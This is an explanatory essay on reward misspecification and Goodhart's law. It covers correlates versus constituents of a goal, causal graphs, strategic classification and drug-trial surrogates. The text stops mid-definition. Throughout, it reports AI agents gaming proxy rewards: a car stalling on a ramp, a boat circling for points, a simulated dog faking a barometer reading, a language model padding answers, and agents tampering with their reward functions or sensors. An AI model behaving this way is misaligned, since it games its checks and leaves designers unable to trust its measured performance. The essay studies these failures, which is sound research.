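# Rewarding correlates of a goal instead of its constituents, and whether the failures are causal Goodhart

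## Proxy rewards, correlates and four kinds of Goodhart failure

In a simulation of highway traffic, a program drives a car that has to merge from an on-ramp. Its designers want short commutes, so they reward it for the average speed of all the cars. A large enough program learns to stop on the ramp. The highway cars then no longer brake to let it in, so average speed rises, but the average commute gets longer because the people in the stopped car are stuck.

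*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses this case to study reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The true reward is what the designer wants to maximize, here short commutes, and the proxy reward is what the agent is trained to maximize, here average speed. Designers use proxies because they are often easier to measure or optimize than the true reward. For example, the engineers of a recommender system may want to make its users better off, but server logs don't record well-being, so they count clicks and minutes watched.

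In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^*(x,y)$ for the true value of an output $y$ in a situation $x$, and $\tilde{r}(x,y)$ for its proxy value. They call the reward misspecified when $\tilde{r}$ fails to rank outputs in the same order as $r^*$. A proxy whose values are all ten times too high is therefore harmless to anyone who only wants to pick the best output, because the order is unchanged. Ranking two outputs in the wrong order can do damage if optimization reaches them.

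Some proxies measure a constituent of the goal, which is a quantity that is part of the goal itself. Improving a constituent alone improves the outcome by definition. If the true reward is a weighted sum of commute time and acceleration (hard acceleration burns fuel), then a shorter commute with the same acceleration is an improvement. A correlate is a feature that varies with the goal in observed cases but is not part of it, such as speed in this example.

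Social scientists make the same distinction when they build indices. In *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, Kruasom (2026) writes that an indicator of a concept such as service quality can be an effect, a cause or a component of it. Dropping one effect makes the measurement less reliable but leaves the concept largely intact, while dropping a component can change what the concept means. Kruasom also warns against inferring an indicator's role from the strength of a correlation. Whether something is a constituent depends on how the designer defines the goal. If a city wanted fast-moving traffic for its own sake, speed would be a constituent of its goal.

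### Kinds of correlate

A correlate can vary with the goal because it helps to cause the goal, because the goal helps to cause it, or because some third factor produces both. Behind this list stands the common cause principle, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*. Suppose two events occur together more often than chance would have it, so that $P(A \,\&\, B) > P(A)P(B)$, and neither causes the other. Then, according to the principle, they have a common cause $C$, and among cases that are alike in $C$ the association disappears: $P(A \,\&\, B \mid C) = P(A \mid C)P(B \mid C)$. (Coincidence in a small sample can also produce a correlation, but more data will remove that one.)

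A correlate that helps to cause the goal is a means. Researchers rely on a means when they test a drug on a "surrogate end point". Trials that wait for heart attacks and deaths are large and slow, so researchers often check whether a drug lowers cholesterol instead. *Causality, mediation and time* explains that this works to the extent that the drug affects the heart by lowering cholesterol. The proxy is also a means in an example from Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, where a household robot earns reward for each movement that brings a mug closer to the sink. Rewarding a means can still fail. If the robot loses no reward for moving away from the sink, it can keep earning reward by carrying the mug back and forth all day.

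An indicator is a correlate that the goal helps to cause. People carry umbrellas because of rain, so umbrellas indicate rain, but carrying one doesn't make it rain. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a robot whose owner wants everything put where it belongs, but which is rewarded based on how much clutter is visible. Tidying reduces visible clutter, but so does pushing things under tables or into the wrong cabinets.

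High-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol, the "good" cholesterol, looks like a case of a shared cause. For decades, people with more of it had fewer heart attacks. But Chiesa and Charakida (2019), in *High-Density Lipoprotein Function and Dysfunction in Health and Disease*, review two genetic studies, with over 165,000 participants in total, in which gene variants that raise HDL cholesterol did not reduce heart attacks. The drugs dalcetrapib and evacetrapib also raised it substantially without benefiting patients. A third drug, anacetrapib, did help, probably because it also lowered LDL cholesterol. HDL cholesterol is most likely a marker of other conditions that affect the heart.

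An authoritative tone may be a correlate of this sort for a language model. Wang and colleagues list it among the features that consistently won approval from human raters. Knowledge of the subject is a plausible shared cause, since writers who have it tend to get the answer right and to sound sure of it.

### How a reward can be wrong

Rewarding a correlate is only one way to write a bad reward. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and sorted them into three error types.

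In misweighting, the proxy includes the same considerations as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong, as when a traffic controller's reward penalizes acceleration too lightly. In a scope error, the proxy covers too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways, because monitoring every road costs too much, may push congestion onto local streets. The highway merge is a wrong-feature error, which Pan and colleagues call ontological misspecification, because the proxy and true reward use different features to capture the same concept.

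Only one of the study's four "wrong features" proxies simply puts a correlate in place of a constituent, by rewarding speed instead of commute time. The pandemic proxy counts infections and the severity of restrictions, which are both constituents of the true reward, but omits the political cost of restricting people who see no sign of an outbreak. The Atari proxy adds a penalty for shooting that the true reward does not contain. In the insulin task, the true reward is the patient's expected bill and the proxy is a medical risk score, which tracks one source of cost (trips to hospital) but misses another (the price of insulin).

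Leaving a concern out is also hard to distinguish from misweighting, since it amounts to giving that concern a weight of zero. So evidence about wrong-feature errors in general is not necessarily evidence about correlates.

### How optimization breaks a proxy

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once it is used for control. Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that "Goodhart's law" covers at least four mechanisms. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) gives his short definitions, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops them more formally. Researchers still use the scheme, as in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026). Most of Garrabrant's illustrations come from basketball, where the goal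 could be a team of skilled players and the proxy could be height, which correlates with skill and also contributes to it directly.

Regressional Goodhart is the failure that comes from noise. Whoever selects for a high proxy value also selects for whatever else made the proxy high, so the goal falls short of what the proxy suggests. In the simplest model the proxy is $M = G + X$, the goal plus independent noise with mean zero. If both are normally distributed and $\mu$ is the average of $G$, then

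$$E[G \mid M = m] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,(m - \mu).$$

If the goal and the proxy's error have equal variances, candidates who score two units above average on the proxy will score, on average, one unit above average on the goal. The tallest candidate is still the best choice for a basketball scout who knows only heights, but he will usually be less exceptional as a player than he is in height. MIRI noted that the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) tall, and that a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

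Data on real drafts loosely fit this picture. According to Scientific American's *What Predicts NBA Success?*, physique and athleticism predicted how early teams drafted a player, but they no longer distinguished productive players from unproductive ones once researchers controlled for past performance, which is a measure closer to the goal.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional kind is not Goodhart's law, because in the plain basketball case height was an imperfect measure before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. That seems right as a point about the name, but the category is still useful as a baseline. Noise alone causes some disappointment, and only a shortfall beyond that amount needs another explanation.

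Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches conditions where the observed relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, grew to 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Any link between height and skill among ordinary players was observed in bodies unlike his. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. If noise is the only problem, expected skill still rises with height, but outside the familiar range it can fall, and moderate optimization may not reveal this in advance.

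In causal Goodhart, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not raise the goal. A coach who puts his players in thick-soled shoes makes them taller but does not improve their play. In MIRI's example, height is the goal instead of the proxy. A person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.

The short definition on MIRI's page ties this failure to a "non-causal correlation" between proxy and goal, which would confine it to indicators and shared causes. The shoe example suggests that this is too narrow. Height does help, and a treatment that made a growing teenager taller might well make him a better player, but the shoes add inches without the benefits of height. Manheim and Garrabrant define the failure more broadly, by what the person who controls the system does, and divide it into subtypes by where in the causal chain that person acts.

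Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, with a different goal, who exploits the proxy. For example, aspiring professional players lie about their height. The false inches help the team no more than the shoes did, but the players add them for their own ends. Similarly, Manheim and Garrabrant say that when a teacher alters test scores, the failure is causal if she uses the scores herself to pursue learning, and adversarial if she works for someone else who uses them. The adversarial category covers cases as different as lying about height and accounting fraud. The critic of the taxonomy considers it a good category but extremely broad compared with the others, and would divide it further.

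### Selection and intervention

Optimization can mean either selection or intervention. Selection is choosing the cases with a high proxy value from those that already exist or that a program samples. Manheim and Garrabrant model it as a filter. A system can be in any of a set of states $s$, each with a goal value $G(s)$ and a proxy value $M(s)$, and the person in charge keeps only the states where $M(s) \geq c$ for some threshold $c$. A scout who calls up everyone over 6 feet 8 inches is selecting, because his choice doesn't change anyone's height or skill. Intervention is acting to change the proxy's value, possibly in a way that bypasses the goal. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection, while causal failure needs an intervention.

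An indicator can be very useful for selecting an outcome even when changing the indicator has no effect on that outcome. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this failure, causal Goodhart, with umbrellas. Suppose it rains on 30 days in 100, and people carry umbrellas on 27 of the rainy days and 7 of the 70 dry ones. Someone who wants to visit on a rainy day and picks a day when people are carrying umbrellas will get rain 27 times in 34, or 79% of the time. Someone who hands out umbrellas every morning will still get rain 30% of the time. In the notation of causal inference, $P(\text{rain} \mid \text{umbrellas})$ is 0.79 and $P(\text{rain} \mid do(\text{umbrellas}))$ is 0.30, where *do* marks a value that somebody has imposed instead of observed. The correlation is real, and the failure doesn't depend on extreme conditions.

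Machine learning involves both selection and intervention. A program that samples a hundred answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest score is selecting. A program that stops a car on a ramp is intervening on the traffic, though training produced that behaviour by selecting whatever scored well.

### From the error to the failure

The type of error someone makes in writing a reward does not determine which kind of Goodhart failure optimization will cause. For example, low visible clutter is an indicator of a tidy house, and rewarding it can fail in all four ways. A buyer who tries fifty cleaning robots for one afternoon each, and keeps the one that left the least clutter in view, has partly selected the robot that got the easiest house (regressional). Someone who searches photographs of ten thousand homes for the barest rooms will find vacant homes (extremal). Shoving toys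 under the sofa is a causal failure, and a manufacturer who learns where the test will take place and clears the rooms the night before causes an adversarial one.

Causal failure can also occur without a wrong feature. If a controller speeds up the monitored highways by holding cars back on side streets, it raises the proxy without improving commutes. The reward's error is one of scope, because it measures speed on only some of the roads. Wrong features also do not always cause harm. Of the four in Pan and colleagues' study, the Atari proxy did not systematically lower the true reward.

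Wang and colleagues come close to defining the most common form of reward hacking as causal Goodhart. They say it amplifies traits that go with high scores but have no causal connection to success at the task. But this description doesn't establish why a given model failed. The model may have produced the trait directly or drifted into outputs unlike any the raters had seen, or someone may have picked its luckiest answers. Calling the failure causal Goodhart requires evidence of how the proxy went up.

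## The case that wrong features fail because the agent acts on the correlate

Designers usually learn which features correlate with a goal by observation. They see that commutes are short when traffic is fast, or that good answers tend to be long, and they base a reward on that pattern. An agent trained on this reward learns whatever actions raise its score, including actions that no one took while the designers were observing. If the rewarded feature is only a correlate, some of those actions may increase it without advancing the goal.

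Under Garrabrant's definition of causal Goodhart, intervening on the proxy may fail to affect the goal. This gives a reason to expect causal Goodhart when a designer rewards a correlate instead of a constituent, though Garrabrant did not draw this inference himself. His definition leaves open how often such interventions fail, and he did not discuss wrong-feature errors, which Pan and colleagues described some years later. Rewarding a constituent avoids this particular failure, although an agent can still sacrifice other parts of the goal to increase that constituent.

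### Which links survive an intervention

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. Behind the arrows are equations, one for each variable, that give its value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. Intervening on the proxy $M$ means discarding its equation and setting $M$ to a chosen value. In the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into $M$ and keeps every arrow that leaves it. With $G$ for the goal and $X$ for a third factor, this is what happens to each kind of correlate:

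| Correlate | Graph as observed | Graph after someone sets $M$ | Does $G$ change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (umbrellas and rain) | $G \rightarrow M$ | $G \quad M$ | No |
| Shared cause (tone and correctness) | $G \leftarrow X \rightarrow M$ | $G \leftarrow X \quad M$ | No |
| Means (LDL cholesterol and heart attacks) | $M \rightarrow G$ | $M \rightarrow G$ | Yes |

All three graphs can produce the same correlation in observed data, so the correlation alone can't tell a designer which row she is in.

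The table seems to show that rewarding a means does not cause these failures, but the coach's thick-soled shoes still need explaining. His full causal graph includes both body height and measured height. Body height affects both how well a player plays and the measurement, while the shoes change only the measurement. So the coach improved measured height, which shares a cause with good play but is not a means to it. Many failures of a supposed means may turn out to be like this, because a reward always depends on a measurement, and the measurement itself rarely brings about the goal.

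An indicator doesn't have to fail, either. A robot that reduces visible clutter by tidying improves the proxy through the goal, so the arrow between them stays intact. The graph shows which routes to a high proxy value exist, but not which one an agent will take, since that depends on how hard each one is.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore recommends testing a proxy under the interventions it will guide, because even if the proxy $M$ and the goal $G$ are correlated in observed outcomes, the policy (the rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected $M$ may not have the highest expected $G$. The paper adds that this doesn't make every proxy harmful.

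### Finding long answers and making answers long

A small model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a company rewards a language model for the length of its answers, a feature that many reward models also score highly. Let $C$ be how much the writer of an answer knows about the question. Knowledge improves the answer's quality $Q$ and also gives the writer more to say, which increases its length $L$:

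$$Q = C + e_1, \qquad L = C + e_2.$$

All three terms on the right are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and for simplicity they are normally distributed. An answer of length 0 therefore has average length. Quality and length have a correlation of 0.5, and an answer observed to have length $l$ has expected quality $l/2$.

Someone who searches a large pile of answers for those with $L = 2$ will find that their expected quality is 1. On average, one of their two extra units of length comes from knowledge and the other from long-windedness.

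Now suppose the model takes average answers and pads them with $A = 2$ units of repetition. Length becomes $C + e_2 + A$, and the equation for quality doesn't change. These answers also have $L = 2$, but their expected quality is 0. If readers find padding tiresome, and each unit lowers quality by 0.2, their expected quality falls to $-0.4$.

The first number already includes a regressional failure, because anyone who took length at face value would have expected a quality of 2 and gets 1. The drop from 1 to 0 needs another explanation, since the lengths are identical and well within the usual range (the standard deviation of $L$ is about 1.4). The answers differ in how they became long.

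Garrabrant's test for causal Goodhart relies on this comparison. He wrote that the failure goes away when someone samples cases with a high proxy value instead of causing the proxy to be high. His example was choosing among algorithms by their scores on test inputs. The choice doesn't affect how well any of the algorithms performs, so it can't cause this kind of failure, though other things might still go wrong.

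The test only works if the sampled cases come from the base policy. Suppose the sampled answers come from a model that has already learned to pad, and that the amount of padding has a variance of 2 and is independent of knowledge. Answers at $L = 2$, measured from the new average, now have an expected quality advantage of 0.5 instead of 1, even if padding doesn't lower quality. Sampling doesn't restore the old relation, because padding has become another source of noise. When the person in charge ignores an additional cause of the metric and only selects on the metric, Manheim and Garrabrant classify the result as a worse regressional failure or an extremal one.

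Garrabrant also admitted that he could not think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. He thought most AI systems did not act in environments where it would be a problem, and that when they did, the errors were easy to avoid. He said most of the human examples he could think of sounded obnoxious, such as eating caviar to become rich.

### Where the intervention lands

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three subtypes, according to which variable the person in charge changes.

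A shared-cause intervention changes the factor behind both the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher whose students take two tests with correlated scores. If she trains general test-taking skills, students may do better on both tests, but those skills, which were one source of the correlation, no longer vary much between students, so the correlation weakens. In the model of long answers, this would mean giving every writer the same excellent knowledge, say $C = 3$. Average quality and average length both rise to 3, and the correlation between them falls from 0.5 to 0. The intervention has worked, although selecting further on length is now useless. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the outcome need not be worse than before, so this subtype gives little support to the idea that acting on a correlate fails to advance the goal.

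An intermediary intervention changes something on the path from the goal to the proxy. Suppose a hospital wants its patients free of infection and tracks their temperature readings. Infection causes fever, and fever causes a high reading. If the nurses bring the fevers down with paracetamol, the readings improve but the infections remain.

In metric manipulation, the person sets the proxy directly and changes nothing else, as a nurse would by cooling the thermometers. The proxy's earlier relationship to the goal then makes no difference. Padding is metric manipulation only if it doesn't affect quality. If each unit of padding directly lowers quality by 0.2, it has a side effect, as most real interventions probably do.

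This can happen even when no one misunderstands the system. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. The model may be entirely accurate, but if he builds enough windmills in one area, they will slow the wind.

### The dog and the barometer

Ashton (2021), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart’s Law and Reinforcement Learning*, built a toy problem that comes close to the AI example Garrabrant lacked. A simulated dog wants to go for a walk and must decide whether to wear a coat. It can see the current weather and a barometer, but not the air pressure. High pressure produces a high reading 90% of the time and sunshine in the next period 90% of the time, and low pressure produces the opposite results equally often. The barometer also has a button that sets the reading to high.

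The dog earns 8 points for a sunny walk without a coat and 4 for a rainy walk with one. It loses 8 points for a wrong choice and 1 for each period it waits or presses the button. In the first experiment, pressure is high or low with equal probability in each period, regardless of earlier periods.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, so going out without a coat is worth 5.12 points on average. After the dog presses the button, the reading carries no information about the weather, so the chance of sun is 50% and the same walk is worth 0 points on average. The dog should therefore wait until the barometer reads high on its own.

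Ashton trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, on the problem ten times each. DQN is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy from experience gathered while following another. A2C is on-policy and learns only about the policy it is currently following. A2C found the best strategy in all ten runs and averaged 4.15 points. In all ten of its runs, DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then walk out without a coat, averaging 2.05 points. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy every time.

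In a second experiment, pressure tended to persist from one period to the next, so the current weather was a further clue. A2C again found the best strategy in every run. DQN settled on the same naive button-pressing in eight runs and on a slightly less naive version in two.

Ashton suspected that DQN's memory contributes to the problem. It stores past experiences without the action that preceded them, so walks after genuine high readings get mixed up with walks after fake ones. Off-policy learning may make this worse by crediting policies that press the button with the success of policies that don't. The on-policy result surprised him, and he thought it might be an artefact of the environment. He also thought showing the dog its previous actions might solve the problem. The experiment shows that a common algorithm can make this error, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

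The dog's reward, however, measured exactly what Ashton wanted the dog to achieve. DQN failed because it learned the wrong thing about how to get the reward. Ashton calls this a cognitive error and distinguishes it from objective misalignment, in which an AI learns to maximize the metric but not its programmer's ultimate goal. A wrong feature in a reward is a case of objective misalignment, since the mistake is the designer's.

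Suppose Ashton had instead rewarded the dog for high readings because walks go well after them. Pressing the button would then be the best policy, even for a dog that understood barometers perfectly. Causal knowledge protects an agent from mistaking a correlate for a cause, but it can make rewarding a correlate worse, because an agent that knows which actions move the proxy can find the easiest one. The car that stops on the highway ramp, for example, isn't wrong about how its actions affect average speed.

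This may explain why Garrabrant had difficulty finding examples. His remark that causal errors are easy to avoid is plausible for a capable agent's beliefs about its own reward, but it doesn't show that a designer can easily avoid rewarding the wrong thing. This difference also means that the barometer experiment supports the causal account of wrong features only by analogy.

### Gaming and improvement

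Research on strategic classification comes closer to the designer's problem. It studies people who know how a decision rule will score them and adapt to it. Much early work treated all such adaptation as manipulation. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement. Gaming changes a person's score without changing the quality the score is meant to predict, while improvement changes both.

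The running example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Some applicants respond by contributing more. If skill leads people to contribute, and contributing teaches them nothing, the company gets more contributions and no more skill. If people learn by contributing, the same response makes them better engineers. The company can't determine which is true from the correlation between contributions and skill alone.

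To decide whether a rule $f$ encourages gaming or improvement, Miller and colleagues ask what each person's quality $Y$ would have been if she had changed her features from $x$ to the ones she chooses in response to the rule, $\Delta(x,f)$. The improvement is the average difference this makes:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X := \Delta(x,f)}\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

They say that a rule incentivizes improvement if $I(f)$ is positive, and gaming otherwise. The person's choice depends on effort as well as causes, because she picks the change with the highest score after subtracting the effort it takes.

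It would be convenient if a rule that uses only indicators always led to gaming, but Miller and colleagues construct a counterexample. Suppose practice causes skill, skill causes contributions, and the company scores contributions alone. Applicants can change how much they practise, and they can also inflate their contributions directly. Let the cost of changing practice by $a_x$ and contributions by $a_z$ be

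$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_{11}a_x^2 + 2c_{12}a_xa_z + c_{22}a_z^2\right), \qquad c_{11}c_{22} - c_{12}^2 = 1.$$

The applicant's best response is to change practice by $-c_{12}$ and contributions by $c_{11}$. Each unit of practice adds one unit of skill, so skill improves by $-c_{12}$. If $c_{12} = 0$, neither activity makes the other easier or harder, so applicants inflate their contributions and their skill stays the same. If $c_{12} = -0.5$, practising makes it easier to contribute, and average skill rises by half a unit even though the company rewards only an indicator. If $c_{12} = 0.5$, practising leaves less time to contribute, and average skill falls by half a unit.

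So rewarding a feature does not necessarily fail just because the feature is a correlate. If padding were harder for a language model than learning, it would respond to a reward for length by learning. The causal account also needs the premise that an agent can usually increase the correlate more easily by bypassing the goal than by pursuing it. That seems likely for stopping a car or repeating a sentence, but it depends on the task and does not follow from the definition.

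Miller and colleagues also prove that designing rules that incentivize improvement is at least as hard as discovering causal structure, because anyone with a general procedure for designing such rules could use it to discover causal structure. A designer therefore can't derive a good incentive from correlations alone. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) concludes from this result that researchers have to make some assumptions about the causal structure, and describes a few ways of doing so, such as indirect experiments during online learning. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020), a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter can find out by watching what happens to people's outcomes as they change the features she scores.

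Job applicants have goals of their own, so their gaming counts as adversarial Goodhart, whereas a program in training may have no aim besides the reward. The mechanism can still be the same. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "cobra effect", named after a story in which the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In their model, someone responding to an incentive finds and changes a cause of the metric that had been constant or unobserved. They call this a form of metric manipulation. Padding fits the description because it was constant at zero in the original answers.

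### Two drugs that improved the proxy

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a 2026 ICML talk, proposes a practical criterion for when to stop optimizing a proxy, which is when improving the proxy no longer brings a matching improvement in the goal. Randomized drug trials can check this directly, because researchers change the proxy in one group of patients, leave it alone in another, and count deaths in both.

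The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing frequent extra heartbeats in people who had recently had a heart attack would prevent sudden death. Its organizers first tried the drugs on each patient and randomized only those whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so they knew that the treatment improved the proxy in the people they were testing. According to NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on flecainide or encainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on placebo.

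Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol by blocking the protein CETP, which moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. Its main trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high risk of heart disease. All took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL cholesterol had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL cholesterol had fallen by 25%, both changes that doctors wanted. Pfizer ended the trial in December 2006 after a safety board counted 82 deaths on torcetrapib and 51 without it (Pink Sheet, 2006).

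An obvious objection is that the drugs may have killed people by some other route, in which case the deaths say little about the correlate. For torcetrapib this is probably right. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, attribute the harm to increases in the hormones aldosterone and cortisol, disturbed blood salts and a rise of 5.4 mmHg in systolic blood pressure. Similar effects appeared in animals that have no CETP, so blocking CETP can't have caused them. The deaths were also spread across unrelated causes. There were 49 cardiovascular deaths on torcetrapib against 35 without it, and 40 against 20 from other causes, including nine deaths from infection against none. (The review's affiliations include a company that makes a newer drug of the same class, which gives it a reason to prefer an explanation specific to torcetrapib.)

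Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, reach a similar conclusion by another method. They took proteins whose levels had changed in the blood of patients on torcetrapib, excluded those that cholesterol itself affects, and used genetic data to estimate the effects of the remaining changes. By these estimates, four of the changes would raise blood pressure, as the drug did.

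The causes of the excess mortality are still not fully settled. Researchers had expected blood pressure to explain part of it, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) notes that patients with larger rises in systolic pressure died less often than those with smaller rises.

Even granting the objection, if higher HDL cholesterol protected the heart, it should have produced some benefit for the side effects to cancel. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that the side effects can't have been large enough. It calculates that they would have had to raise mortality by about 125% to cancel expected reductions of 25% from lower LDL and 75% from higher HDL and still produce the 25% increase it gives for the trial. This calculation assumes that each 1% improvement in cholesterol cuts deaths by 1%, which is far too generous. By the rule of thumb that Nurmohamed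 and colleagues use, torcetrapib's effect on LDL should have cut cardiovascular risk by only about 13%.

Dalcetrapib, one of the drugs that raised HDL cholesterol without helping patients, provides better evidence because it changed little besides this correlate. Nurmohamed and colleagues report on a trial of 15,871 patients in which HDL rose by 31–40% on the drug and by 4–11% on placebo. LDL cholesterol hardly changed, and systolic blood pressure differed by 0.6 mmHg. The rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the drug was 1.04 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.16).

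CAST has no equivalent of dalcetrapib. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* attributes the excess deaths to dangerous arrhythmias that the drugs provoked, and 43 patients on the drugs died of arrhythmia, compared with 16 on placebo. But the investigators wrote that the mechanism was unknown, and deaths from other heart problems were also more common on the drugs, at 17 against 5. A follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early, with higher mortality in the treated group. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival. The trial showed this only for suppression with the drugs it tested. A harmless way of stopping the extra beats might save lives, and CAST could not have detected that. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* adds that doctors have often applied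 the result to kinds of heart disease that the trial never studied.

Harm by another route still fits the broad definition of causal Goodhart, because the proxy rises and the goal does not. But rewarding a constituent would not have prevented it. A drug that stopped fatal heart attacks but caused more fatal infections would do well on a constituent of survival and could still kill more people than it saved. In the padding example, expected quality falls from 1 to 0 because the reward is for a correlate, and falls further to $-0.4$ as a side effect of the padding. The deaths on torcetrapib are like the second fall. The uneventful dalcetrapib trial is therefore more useful than either of the trials in which people died as evidence that rewarding a correlate fails because it is a correlate.

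## The case that wrong features fail outside familiar conditions

Extremal Goodhart is an alternative to the causal explanation of why a badly chosen reward fails. Among human drivers, nearly all of whom are trying to get somewhere, higher speed goes with shorter commutes, but this correlation may not hold for an agent that does things no commuter would do. On this view, the direction of causation matters less than how much the agent's behavior differs from what the designer observed.

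Garrabrant gave a mathematical example of such a failure that involves no intervention. Pairs of proxy and goal values are drawn from a normal distribution in which the two are correlated, and every pair outside a large circle is discarded as impossible. Suppose the correlation is 0.6, both variances are 1 and the circle has a radius of 5. Pairs with a proxy value of 2 then have an average goal value of about 1.2. Someone who draws more and more pairs and always keeps the one with the highest proxy value will at first tend to find better goal values too. With enough draws, however, the pair kept comes close to the rightmost point of the circle, where the proxy is 5 and the goal is 0, because the outcome then depends on the boundary of what is possible and hardly at all on the correlation.

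### Which design errors are extremal

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law*, apply Garrabrant's kinds to the design of rewards. They start from a taxonomy with three versions of an agent's objective: the ideal specification (what the designer wishes for), the design specification (the objective she states) and the revealed specification (the objective that someone could infer from the agent's behaviour). To these they add a model specification, which is the best reward anyone could write in the chosen formalism, and an implementation specification, which is something a computer can run. Most of the gaps between neighbouring specifications then have their own kind of failure:

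| Gap | What goes wrong | Kind of Goodhart |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal to model | The formalism can't fully express what the designer wants | Regressional |
| Model to design | The designer writes a worse reward than the formalism allows | Extremal |
| Design to implementation | The agent exploits a flaw in the running system, for example by overwriting its reward | Causal |
| Implementation to revealed | The agent behaves badly for other reasons, such as unsafe exploration | None in particular |

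*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a boat race in the video game Coast Runners as an example of a badly designed proxy. The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, and to help it learn, they rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. This reward changed the best policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over.

Krakovna and Kumar describe following the track as a local maximum of the proxy. Slightly worse racing earns less reward, so the proxy looks right to anyone who considers only boats that race. Going in circles, a very different strategy, earns more. They call this an extremal failure due to regime change, because the designers wrote the reward for racing and it no longer reflects their goal once the boat stops racing.

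In the vase example, by contrast, the behavior the owner wants does maximize the proxy. A robot earns 10 points for carrying a box across a room, and its reward ignores a vase in the way. It earns the same 10 points whether it goes around the vase or knocks it over, so it has no reason to prefer the route its owner wants. Krakovna and Kumar also classify this as extremal, due to model insufficiency, because the proxy doesn't change with something that matters, and maximizing it can lead the robot to states where the proxy approximates the goal badly. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the vase is an omitted concern, not a correlate standing in for a constituent.

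They use the term causal Goodhart only for tampering. In the simulated game Rocks & Diamonds, the goal is the number of diamonds the agent delivers to a certain area. If the agent can alter the reward function so that it also counts rocks, the agent can raise its reward without delivering another diamond. It might also interfere with its sensors or the human feedback it learns from. The causal graph is $G \rightarrow M \leftarrow W$, where $W$ is whatever part of the reward process the agent has changed.

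Krakovna and Kumar were unsure that the model specification divides regressional from extremal failures, since a poor choice of formalism could also produce systematic errors of the extremal kind. For example, if traffic software reports vehicle speeds but not journey times, average speed could be the best reward anyone can write with it, and the mapping would label the error regressional. If the software reports both, the same reward leads to an extremal failure, even though the agent's behaviour could be the same in both cases.

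They couldn't place adversarial Goodhart either, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the goal and the proxy. In a later comment, one of the two researchers still endorsed the mapping but regretted that few readers had proposed other ways to match the concepts. The mapping therefore reflects how the two of them would classify these failures, and it has had little testing.

### A definition based on ordinary behaviour

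Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give "familiar conditions" a precise meaning by choosing a base policy, such as typical human driving, and recording what happens under it. They argue that designers do something similar when they imagine a range of behaviour and write a reward that captures the goal within it.

The record takes the form of an occupancy measure. For a policy $\pi$, this is the share of time that the agent spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$, with later steps counting for less:

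$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The average reward under the policy, $J(\pi,R)$, is then the reward for each state and action weighted by its share. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde{R}}$ for their standard deviations under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call $\tilde{R}$ an $r$-correlated proxy if

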